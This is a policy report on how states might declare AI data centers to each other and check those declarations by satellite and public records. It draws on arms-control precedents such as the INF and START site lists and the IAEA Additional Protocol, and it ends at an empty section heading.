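# Declaring AI Data Centers to Other States and Checking the Declarations from Outside

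## What would it mean for a state to declare its AI data centers?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings under one chip owner or operator, that houses chips specialized for AI. Companies use these sites to train AI models, experiment on them and run them for customers. To declare a site, a state would formally list it for other states, saying where it is, where its boundary lies and what it contains. The other states could then check the declaration from outside, using satellite images, electricity records and building permits.

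States have exchanged lists of this kind for missile bases and nuclear facilities, but no such regime exists for AI data centers. In April 2026, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) still discussed an AI oversight treaty between the United States and China only as a hypothetical. Outsiders, however, already routinely measure data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes a database of 96 large AI sites whose combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts exceeds the peak electricity demand of New York City. It builds the entries from satellite images, permits and company statements, and no government vouches for them. In a declaration, a state would officially vouch for the information about its own sites, and other governments could hold the state to it.

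### Electricity in, heat out

Electricity usually reaches a large site through a substation, a yard of transformers that lowers the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the buildings can use. Some operators also generate their own electricity. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, the plan was to start with on-site gas generation and add grid power later. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, stand beside the halls in case the main supply fails.

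Inside, equipment converts the current further and sends it to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a common rack from the chipmaker Nvidia that holds 72 AI chips, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Engineers pack the chips close together because the chips have to exchange data quickly, and this crowding is why the cooling is so conspicuous.

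Much of a data center's electricity never reaches its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that, in recent Nvidia systems, a server at peak operation draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips alone, because it also contains ordinary processors and networking parts. Switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that figure by a further 1.14, and cooling, lighting and conversion losses multiply it by about 1.4. The whole facility therefore draws about 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips, which receive roughly 41 percent of the total.

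Nearly all of this energy becomes heat, whichever part of the data center uses it. A chip computes by moving charge through tiny switches and wires, whose resistance turns the electrical energy into heat. The stored results hold almost no energy, and the light that carries data out through optical fiber removes very little. Aluminum leaving a smelter carries away part of the energy used to make it, as chemical energy in the metal, but a data center has no comparable product. If it draws 100 megawatts (MW), it has to shed close to 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs.

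Fans and air conditioning cannot remove enough heat from modern AI racks because the racks are too dense. Operators instead run a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. Some sites then use air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators and blow outside air over their coils. Others pass the heat to a second loop of water and let some of that water evaporate in a cooling tower. Both kinds of equipment need open air, so they normally stand on the roof or around the building. Their size also depends on the site's electrical load. Epoch AI's *Methodology* places a site's total cooling capacity somewhere between the power of its computing equipment and the power of the whole facility, because the cooling equipment must also remove heat from power supplies and lights. An observer who can estimate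 the cooling capacity can therefore estimate the power of the computing equipment.

### Units of power and computing

When a company announces a "300-megawatt data center", it may mean either of two quantities. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, including servers, networking and storage. Facility power is IT power plus the electricity for cooling, power conversion and lighting. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak PUE (PUE stands for power usage effectiveness):

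facility power = IT power × peak PUE

At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 300 MW of facility power has about 214 MW for computing, while a site with 300 MW of IT power needs 420 MW in all. A declaration of 300 MW that didn't specify facility or IT power could describe either site.

Ordinary PUE, the better-known measure, compares energy used over a period such as a year. It tends to be lower than peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. Average power use is also lower than capacity, typically 60 to 80 percent of it for sites in the database, because of idle time and maintenance.

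Megawatts measure electricity, and a rival state will care more about computing. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format common in AI training. One H100 performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. Epoch AI's record for Abilene with two buildings operating shows how the units fit together:

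- IT power: 206 MW
- Facility power: 206 MW × 1.4 ≈ 288 MW
- Computing capacity: 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 254,700 H100e

The last line is less certain than it looks. Where nobody has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers their type from the owner and the date, then estimates their number by dividing the estimated power by the power each chip needs. The type of chip matters a good deal. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest IT power in the database, at 1,037 MW, and about 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis has more computing capacity, about 1,112,000 H100e, with 946 MW. A peak figure also doesn't show how heavily the chips are used or what they are used for.

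### Why list buildings and not software

An AI model is the product of data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with access can copy them without any visible sign. The same is true of a finished model, which is a file of numbers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge it extremely difficult for a state to show credibly that data has not been copied, and they regard hardware as the input most open to control. Chips exist in finite numbers, and someone has to make, ship, house and power them.

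They compare AI systems with cyber weapons, which a programmer in any country can build with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary equipment. Training an AI system of even middling significance cost at least tens of millions of dollars when they wrote, and the leading systems needed highly visible infrastructure. This makes large-scale training easier to detect, but the advantage weakens after training. A user can modify an openly released model and run it on a small scale on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars, without a large building.

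Observing a data center from outside doesn't show what it is used for. The same chips can train a language model, answer customers' questions or serve a military user, and the cooling plant looks the same from orbit in all three cases. Harack and colleagues conclude that satellite images can show a data center's rough scale, and other sources can give some idea of its hardware, but the computations are invisible by default. A list of sites therefore gives other states information about computing capacity, but not about how that capacity is used.

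### Declarations, confidence-building and national technical means

A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that states take to reduce mistrust through information or contact without limiting what they may own. Advance notice of a military exercise is one example. Harack and colleagues largely leave such measures out of their study, but they say in a note that the measures are useful where states have agreed no regime, can supplement verification, and are not intended to be verifiable. A list of AI data centers would fit the last point poorly, because rivals could check a good part of it even if a state offered it as a courtesy and did not promise to admit inspectors.

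Their main tools would be national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used to check what another state has declared. The phrase comes from arms control, where states relied on unilateral checks alone for every nuclear weapons agreement before 1987, as Harack and colleagues note. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also counts whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence as national technical means, because a government can use them without the other side's consent. This report uses the narrower sense because those sources, though they may well matter in practice, work quite differently from a satellite.

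A declaration is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it should have. Correctness is much easier to check, because each entry describes a known place that a rival can go and look at. To check completeness, the rival has to show that nothing undeclared exists elsewhere. According to Harack and colleagues, verifiers usually deal with this imbalance by anchoring their work on declared sites and searching for omissions in parallel. Knowing the total stock of a key input, such as chips, also helps. The more of a country's chips its declared sites account for, the fewer remain for a hidden one.

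### Who has proposed outside checks, and for what

The proposals come from a small body of research on verifying AI agreements more demanding than an exchange of lists. In an early paper from August 2024, Wasil and colleagues asked how states might catch violations of an agreement that limited the size of data centers or training runs. They listed ten methods, drawn from the literature and informal interviews. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, including remote sensing and monitoring energy use. Three depend on inspections and two on features built into chips. The researchers expected the first five to work best against large violations, and described ways to evade them, such as putting a data center underground or inside a power plant.

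Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more skeptical of looking for buildings. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) describes the purpose of the work as checking an agreement to halt or limit AI development. To locate computing capacity, they would mainly track chips through the supply chain. States would report the chips they hold, inspectors would count them, and cameras or on-chip mechanisms would confirm that they are not moved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders could reliably find covert data centers, and they expect developers to get better at distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model together. These are strong reasons for skepticism if a state is determined to evade a ban, but they matter less if the aim is a reasonable picture of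 a rival's largest sites. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centers as well as chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also give outside observation a minor role in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review. They divide the task into confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, either at known data centers or at hidden ones. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They would rely mainly on chip security features, monitoring devices attached to the hardware, and people (whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence services). They include satellite images only among the less robust supplements.

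Of the four, Harack and colleagues come closest to the arrangement described here. They think states could use satellites and intelligence to learn the broad shape of each other's investments in computing and power, and to limit how much a state can falsify or omit in its declaration without being caught. But they think outside observation is not enough to check rules about what the computers may do, and that states would have to cooperate in checking those. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) continues the borrowing from nuclear practice by going through the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, one by one.

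### A list to inform and a list to support a limit

Much of this skepticism concerns agreements that restrict AI development. A state might instead declare its sites only to inform others, so that a rival's planners need not assume the worst about every large construction project. Such a list can be useful even if it is imperfect. If a state declares 200 MW of IT power for a site that really has 230 MW, a rival still knows where the site is and roughly how large it is. Omitting a site would damage trust but would not violate any limit.

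Now suppose the two states have agreed to a ceiling of 200 MW per site. The extra 30 MW is then a violation, and a check too coarse to detect it is inadequate. Omitting a site becomes the obvious way to cheat, so completeness matters at least as much as correctness. If the agreement limits training runs instead of buildings, even a complete and accurate list is not enough, because the parties would also need to know what the chips are computing.

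States have demanded more proof of compliance when they had more to lose from violations. Harack and colleagues note that governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention took decades because the verification problem had to be solved first. A declaration that only lists data centers, without limiting them, would require less trust than either convention.

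States could start with the modest version and build on it. Harack and colleagues favor gradual implementation, with early steps by one state or a few growing into broader cooperation. But a government that expects a voluntary list to become the baseline for a later limit has a reason to leave sites off the list from the start, or to overstate the capacity of the sites it declares if it thinks the limit will be proportional to what each state already has.

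## How have arms control treaties used lists of declared sites?

Governments have kept lists of declared sites for decades, mostly for nuclear missiles. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow used them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and New START of 2010 capped the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers. All three lists supported a ban or a cap, so each side had reason to worry about what the other had left out. Lists used only to share information are less common, though India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every year.

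States did much of the checking by satellite. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia collect most of the information they need through national technical means, and since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges and on-site inspections to confirm that information. The United States has regarded a treaty as effectively verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if it could not detect every violation.

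### The INF list of missile bases

The United States and the Soviet Union attached their list to the INF Treaty as the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. It covers every missile and launcher of the banned types as of November 1, 1987, base by base. Each base also had a site diagram showing its boundary. The entry for the American base at Greenham Common in England gives its coordinates to the second of arc (about 30 meters) and lists 101 missiles in their launch canisters, 29 launchers and 7 training canisters. The entry for Postavy, a Soviet base in what is now Belarus, lists nine SS-20 missiles, nine launchers and nine fixed structures to house the launchers. Woensdrecht in the Netherlands is listed with no missiles or launchers, so the list could include a site that was still empty.

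The INF Treaty's list of declared sites recorded where missiles were and also limited where they could be (Reagan Library, 1987). Until they were destroyed, missiles could be only at listed places or in transit between them, and neither side could add a base or redraw a boundary. A transit could last no more than 25 days. The owner had to report it within 48 hours of its end and give at least one location for the missile for every four days of the trip. These rules made omissions easier to catch, because a single SS-20 found at an unlisted base would have shown a violation, even if the United States had not counted every Soviet missile.

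Each side updated its data within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force and every six months after that. At the start, inspectors had 60 days to visit all the listed bases and most of the support facilities and count what was there. After that, each side could make 20 visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. These visits covered only listed and formerly listed sites. Inspectors also watched the gates of missile plants at Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah, around the clock. Each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to find bases missing from the list.

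The treaty made satellite monitoring easier by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to conceal things from them, apart from normal shelters and training practices. A more unusual provision covered bases for longer-range road-mobile missiles, which the treaty did not ban. Six times a year, for up to three years, one side could ask the other to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at such a base. The host had six hours to move the missiles into the open and had to leave them there until twelve hours after the request. The side that made the request could then use satellite photographs to check that none of the missiles were banned ones.

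### START's site diagrams

START covered far more places, including submarine bases, airfields, factories, repair shops and test ranges. The parties exchanged their first data, current as of September 1, 1990, before they signed. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required every site diagram to be drawn to scale and to show a north arrow, a reference point with coordinates, and all road and rail entrances. Boundaries had to follow roads, fences, railroad tracks or rivers where possible, so that both sides could find them on the ground.

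The diagrams also had to show some buildings that held no declared items. A building had to appear if it was intended for such items and large enough to hold one, unless its entrance was too small for the item to fit through. For an underground structure, the diagram had to mark the entrances and outline the space below. These rules denied the host an easy excuse for keeping inspectors out of a suspicious building. The host also could not move a boundary to exclude a building without explaining what would happen to that building, and the two sides had to agree on the new boundary and on how to inspect the excluded part.

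The parties updated the data every six months and also had to give notice of a change within five days. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, explains that listing a number did not mean the other side accepted it, except where the parties had expressly agreed. Washington could therefore challenge a Soviet figure years later, and Moscow could not argue that the listing showed Washington's approval. The list could also show openly that a party was above a coming limit. The Soviet Union declared 37 fixed test launchers when the limit was to be 25, so it had to destroy 12 before the treaty took effect.

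The Federation of American Scientists notes that START allowed 12 types of on-site inspection, including up to 15 inspections a year to confirm updated data. Even "suspect-site" inspections, which looked for covert assembly of mobile missiles, took place at facilities named in advance in the database. Some sensitive places, such as naval shipyards, were exempt. The parties kept inspectors out of shipyards by listing a submarine under overhaul at its home base. They accepted this because they could not adequately protect the equipment in a shipyard and because satellites could generally track submarines.

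The two sides took questions to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where their officials met. One question concerned Bershet', a Russian base for missiles carried on trains. A diagram of such a base had to show all its rail lines, but the one for Bershet' left out some spurs. The US State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) record that the United States had no further questions after the two sides reached an understanding about the spurs. A working list probably produces many minor questions like this one, in which someone notices that a drawing doesn't match the site and the owner has to explain the difference.

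### New START and the warheads inside

New START kept a list of numbers, types and locations for use alongside satellites but made inspections cheaper and simpler, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) gives the schedule: first data within 45 days, updates every six months, and 18 inspections a year. Each missile also carried a unique identifier. The US Department of Defense's notice form for reporting a prototype missile has fields for the identifier, the location by name and coordinates, and the date of the change.

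The treaty also defined when each new weapon began to count. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a missile silo counted once its door had been installed and closed, a submarine's launch tubes once the submarine was in the water, and a bomber once its airframe had left the building where it was assembled. Satellites have some chance of detecting each of these events. Each side also gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left its factory, which helped the other side track it by satellite.

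Warheads were harder to count because they sit under the missile's nose cone. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that many. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate but made inspections much more important. Data centers present a similar choice, because a satellite can observe the building and its cooling plant but not the chips inside. The parties could agree on a standard amount of computing to assign to a building, or they could ask for the real figure and accept that it will be difficult to check from outside.

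### What became of the three treaties

Both sides had destroyed their declared INF missiles by 1991, and the right to inspect ended ten years later. The treaty failed over a cruise missile that was never on the list and that Russia insisted had too short a range to be covered. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing Russian noncompliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Both countries suspended participation on February 2, 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later.

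START expired in December 2009. New START entered into force in February 2011 and expired on February 5, 2026, after its one permitted extension. The pandemic had halted its inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Data exchanges continued for almost three more years, until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine. The United States began withholding data in return.

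This last period is encouraging in one respect, because the exchange of lists continued for a while without anyone entering a base. But it shows how easily a government can stop sending updates. Satellites can still photograph known sites afterward, but rivals lose the official figures to compare with the pictures.

### Objects of verification in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. These weapons were spread over many barracks, depots and airfields, so the parties based the number of inspections each country had to accept on the number of "objects of verification" it had declared.

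An object of verification was usually a military unit, such as a regiment holding equipment that the treaty limited, though storage depots, repair units and some other facilities also qualified. A declared site was the place where one or more of these objects were located, so three regiments in one barracks counted as three objects at one site. Each year the parties exchanged information on the location and holdings of their units.

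The quota changed as the treaty took effect. In the first 120 days, a state had to accept inspections equal to 20 percent of its objects of verification. The quota fell to 10 percent a year during the three years of reductions, rose to 20 percent for another 120-day check, and was 15 percent a year after that. A state with 200 objects would have received 40 inspections in the first 120 days, 20 a year during the reductions, and 30 a year after the second check.

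Tying inspections to the list in this way was fair to small countries, but it gave every country a reason to declare fewer objects. The CFE Treaty partly offset this by allowing "challenge" inspections of areas outside the declared sites, although a host could refuse one if it offered reasonable assurance that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty. The Soviet Union also avoided the limits on large quantities of equipment by moving it east of the Urals, where they did not apply, before signing.

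Satellite checks need no quota, so a list of data centers checked only from outside would avoid some of this trouble, but the problem would return if states later added visits. Suppose a country has five campuses with ten buildings each. Under a quota of 15 percent a year, it would have to accept seven or eight visits annually if each building counts as an object, but less than one if each campus does. States would need to agree on the unit before attaching obligations to it.

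Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and completed its withdrawal in November 2023, when the NATO members suspended the treaty's operation.

### Iraq's correct but incomplete declaration

Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all its nuclear material. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research center, and found that the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was there and that the accounts were in order.

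After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to reveal its nuclear work and gave the IAEA much broader powers to look for it. Within a few months, inspectors found a large secret program to enrich uranium, which can turn it into material for a bomb. The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and a second was under construction at Ash Sharqat. Iraq had also been working on gas centrifuges and a weapon design. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the IAEA's routine inspections did not cover.

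Iraq's declaration was largely correct about the material it listed, but badly incomplete. Although the IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material, declared or not, in practice its inspectors concentrated on confirming the declared material, so more visits of the same kind would have confirmed the same facts again.

The case also shows that a site can be visible to satellites without analysts recognizing its purpose. Tarmiya was a big industrial complex, and its enrichment equipment needed a great deal of electricity, but Western intelligence had not recognized it as an enrichment plant before the war. Analysts could likewise see a hidden data center as a large building with a substation and take it for an ordinary factory.

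### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. Each state adopts it through a separate agreement, and more than 140 have brought theirs into force. Declarations under the older agreements focused on nuclear material and the facilities that held it. The protocol also requires a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building on it, including the building's use and, if they aren't obvious from the use, its contents. The state submits this information within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and updates it by May 15 each year.

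The protocol defines a site broadly enough to catch the kind of omission found at Tuwaitha. A site includes the area the state has already marked out for a nuclear facility, along with nearby installations that provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment and the shielded rooms where workers handle radioactive material. The state must declare office blocks and workshops inside the boundary even if they contain no nuclear material. It must also report some places elsewhere, including factories that make centrifuge parts.

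Inspectors may go to any place on a site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours or less if they are already there for another inspection. Under the protocol, they do not mechanically check every entry, but use access selectively to make sure there is no undeclared nuclear work. If something looks wrong or missing, the agency normally asks the state to explain before asking to visit. The state can arrange a visit so that inspectors don't see commercial secrets, provided they can still answer their question.

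For a state with only the older type of agreement, the IAEA reports on whether declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. For a state with an Additional Protocol, it may eventually conclude that *all* nuclear material has, which implies that the state's declaration is complete. Reaching that conclusion often takes years and requires information from many sources besides the declaration. Anyone checking a list of data centers mainly against satellite images would start with much less information.

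### Would these conditions hold for data centers?

The missile lists worked largely because the sites had clear boundaries and their contents could be counted. Both sides also used the same definitions, had to report changes, and had a set channel for raising questions. Data centers meet some of these conditions better than missiles did.

Data centers are easier to locate than road-mobile missiles. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a base's road-mobile missiles could operate across an area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, whereas a data center is a building with a connection to the electricity supply and often a fence. The START rule about which buildings to draw would need changing, though, because few doors are large enough for a missile, while an AI rack a little over two meters tall can go into almost any warehouse. A better test would be whether the building has, or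 could soon have, enough power and cooling to run a large number of chips.

Chips are much harder to count than missiles. Hundreds of thousands of chips cannot be rolled outside and photographed like the nine missiles at Postavy, and an operator can replace them without much visible change to the building. A START-style rule could assign a standard computing capacity to each megawatt, but the standard would have to depend on the chip. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 has about 1,175 H100e per megawatt of IT power and Amazon's New Carlisle site about 789. A single standard would be far off for at least one of them, and it would go out of date with each new generation of chips.

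Unique identifiers for chips might help, as they did for missiles. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes international AI institutions modeled partly on nuclear ones, with identifiers and a registry for the most advanced chips as an early step. These would also suit the chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart favor. But a registry needs cooperation from inside the data center or from the chipmaker, and satellites alone could not check it.

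The INF Treaty could list the missiles it covered by name because there were only a few types and it banned new ones. It defined the range of an unnamed ballistic missile as the greatest distance over which the missile had been tested, which avoided arguments about the designer's intentions. For an unnamed cruise missile, the range was the distance the standard design could fly before running out of fuel. AI chips would need a definition based on performance, since a list of model names would soon be obsolete. Scher and Thiergart point out that American export controls already distinguish AI chips from others, so drafters would have a starting point. But a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary hardware as chips improved. The parties would have to revise it regularly, and each revision would change which sites belonged on the list.

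Updates every six months could probably keep up with building construction, but they might miss a change of chips for months. START's five-day reporting rule would be quicker if the parties could agree on what counts as a change, since reporting every failed server would be impractical. New START's method of using a visible event to mark a change, such as the closing of a silo door, seems more promising for new buildings than for new equipment inside old ones.

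A forum for questions is the easiest condition to copy. The main complication is private ownership. The Soviet and American governments owned their missiles and could order a base commander to open the roofs. With a data center, the operator, the chip owner and the user may be separate companies, and the host state may not know the details itself. Treaty declarations have covered private industry before. The INF plant at Magna belonged to a private company, Hercules, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare private chemical plants. Belfield would likewise start with domestic rules that require companies to report large data centers to their own governments, and later have an international agency monitor those national systems. He expects governance to focus on five to ten of the largest companies, which is a manageable number.

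But governments need lasting legal authority to collect the information. When Belfield wrote, an executive order required American companies to report large computing clusters, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. A state that cannot compel its companies to report could still publish a list, but if a rival asked about an unexplained building on a campus, the state might be able to share only what the company chose to disclose.

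## What would an entry for an AI data center contain?

An entry would first have to define which buildings belong to the data center, because every number in it depends on that. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share a chip owner or a facility operator. It sets no fixed distance but normally expects the buildings to be less than 10 kilometers apart, and they need not be on the same network.

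The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a hard case for any such rule. The developer Crusoe is building eight buildings there for chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a plan to expand, and Microsoft took over the project next door (O'Brien 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). Crusoe (2026) plans two buildings for Microsoft, each with 336 MW of IT power, and puts the combined capacity of all ten buildings at 2.1 GW. Data Center Map, a commercial directory, lists the *Crusoe Abilene Microsoft Campus* at the same street address as the OpenAI campus. The developer Vantage is building another campus 20 kilometers away, also for chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

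The table shows how the list would change with the rule, assuming that Microsoft owns the chips in its two buildings.

| Rule | Resulting entries | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per building | 8 for Stargate Abilene, 2 for Microsoft, 10 for Shackelford | 103 MW, 336 MW and about 140 MW each |
| Same chip owner, under 10 km | Stargate Abilene; Microsoft; Shackelford | 824 MW; 672 MW; 1,400 MW |
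| Same operator, under 10 km | All ten Abilene buildings; Shackelford | 1,496 MW; 1,400 MW |
| Same chip owner, under 25 km | Stargate Abilene with Shackelford; Microsoft | 2,224 MW; 672 MW |

Under a limit of 1,000 MW per site, the Stargate campus in Abilene would comply if the parties grouped buildings by chip owner but exceed the limit if they grouped them by operator. Epoch AI's definition allows either grouping, although its own entry for the campus includes only eight buildings. A research group can settle such cases by judgment. Governments could instead draw the boundary along fences and roads, as START did, and record each building's operator and chip owner. A sale of chips would then change the recorded owner but not the boundary.

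The boundary may also include buildings that hold no AI chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent building from its entry for Meta's Prometheus site after an expert familiar with the project corrected its assumptions, according to its *Changelog*. The site's expected capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. A declared diagram could include buildings like these and label them as non-AI, much as START's diagrams showed some buildings that held no missiles.

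### How large a site must be

The European Union already runs a reporting scheme to improve the energy efficiency of data centers of all kinds. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report once their installed IT power reaches 500 kilowatts. Some proposed AI treaties would set lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, one of which would monitor computing equal to just 16 H100 chips. Two others would require licenses above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 50 and 500 H100e if the operations are 8-bit.

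A threshold based on facility power would treat similar sites differently. Two sites with 80 MW of IT power each could run the same computing equipment, but one with a peak PUE of 1.2 would need 96 MW in total, while one with a peak PUE of 1.4 would need 112 MW. If the threshold were 100 MW of facility power, only the less efficient site would go on the list.

A threshold in H100e would correspond to buildings of very different sizes, depending on the chips. A threshold of 100,000 H100e would equal about 127 MW of IT power at Amazon's New Carlisle site but, on Epoch AI's projection, only 39 MW at Shackelford. An observer who guessed wrong about the chips could therefore be wrong about whether a site had to be declared. IT power is probably the best of the three measures for a threshold, with H100e as a separate field. The parties would still need to lower the threshold from time to time,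 because a site just under it could hold more computing power with each new generation of chips.

States would also have to specify which measure of IT power they are declaring. The European Commission distinguishes installed demand, which is the total power demand of the equipment in the rooms, from rated load, which is the most that the building's power and cooling can support. A finished but half-empty hall has a high rated load and a low installed demand. Rated load is easier to check from outside because the cooling plant is visible before the chips arrive.

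*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) gives the best available counts of data centers by size. It estimated, with 70 percent confidence, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers with a facility power above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These estimates predate most of the recent construction and rely on data that cover China poorly. They also include every kind of data center, and only a small fraction held large AI clusters. A list of AI data centers would be shorter, but someone would have to know which chips each building held before leaving it out.

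Lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW multiplies the number of candidate sites by between 8 and 90. If an analyst took one day per site and worked 220 days a year, checking 1,325 sites would take six years of labor and checking 30,000 would take 136. Koopmanschap and Barten also judge that satellites reliably detect data centers only above about 10 MW, so many of the extra entries would be hard to check even with enough staff.

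A high threshold could also leave out much of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that its database, whose 96 sites average 157 MW of IT power, covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. It warns that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. States might reasonably compromise by listing sites above 10 MW individually and giving one national total for the rest. This would keep the list short enough to read, though the total would be hard to verify.

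### The fields

Ten fields would cover most of what another state needs in order to find a site and compare it with the declaration.

| Field | Main way for others to learn it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and boundary | Visible from outside | The legal boundary may differ from the fence |
| Buildings | Visible from outside | Their contents are not visible |
| Power connection | Visible from outside | The rated capacity is usually in records |
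| On-site generation | Visible from outside | Permits give the capacity, but not always the actual use |
| Cooling type | Visible from outside | A few designs have no obvious outdoor equipment |
| IT power | Known exactly only to the declarer | Others can estimate it from the cooling |
| Construction stage | Visible from outside | The start of operation often is not |
| Operator | Found in records | Permits may name a subsidiary |
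| Chip owner | Found in records, if a company has disclosed it | Otherwise only the declarer can supply it |
| Class of user | Known only to the declarer, unless a company discloses it | One site may have several users |

Precise coordinates matter most, since an observer can't check any of the other fields without finding the site. The EU scheme asks only for the municipality's code, and a draft revision by the European Commission (2026) would replace it with the code of a larger statistical region. That may be enough for energy statistics, but a rival's analysts would have to search the region and guess which building the entry described.

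In a colocation data center, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and its customers install their own servers. The operator may not know exactly what those servers contain. The EU rules allow the operator to collect the figures from its customers through an anonymous internal system, and for the first two reporting periods it could submit partial data if it estimated how much of the floor the data covered. A state would therefore need legal authority to collect entries from chip owners as well as operators.

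Epoch AI's results give a rough idea of how much outsiders can learn without a declaration. Epoch AI has a street address for 82 of the 96 sites it covers, a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71. It labels each owner and user as confident, likely or speculative, so the owner and user counts include some guesses. Where several companies rent capacity at one site, it often can't tell how much each uses.

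"Class of user" would be a category such as commercial AI developers, cloud customers or government agencies. The host state could declare it without naming a customer, so it would be easier to obtain, but a rival state would have little to check it against.

### What companies would want kept confidential

The EU scheme has already led to a dispute over secrecy. Governments and the Commission can see the reports on individual data centers, but the public gets only national and EU totals. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had secured the confidentiality clause. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* quotes the lobby group's worry that competitors and campaign groups would request the data under transparency laws. Members of the European Parliament later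 objected in a letter that the clause was almost identical to the industry's wording, according to Euronews (2026).

The objections concerned data on individual sites, such as energy and water use, but companies do make some facts about their sites public. Crusoe, for example, announced the location, IT power, power plant and customer of its new Abilene campus. Companies would probably resist giving the exact number of chips, the monthly electricity use and the share of a site that each customer rents, because a competitor could infer from these how busy the site was and what the operator charged. Companies might also object to declaring a project before they had bought all the land.

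An entry can omit most of this information. It needs a site's capacity and class of user, but not its monthly consumption or the contract. It would also contain no models, data or code, which Baker and colleagues consider the information most in need of protection. For the remaining sensitive fields, states could copy the EU's division and show full entries only to governments. That would address the companies' concern about competitors, but not a concern about the foreign government receiving the list.

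### When to update an entry

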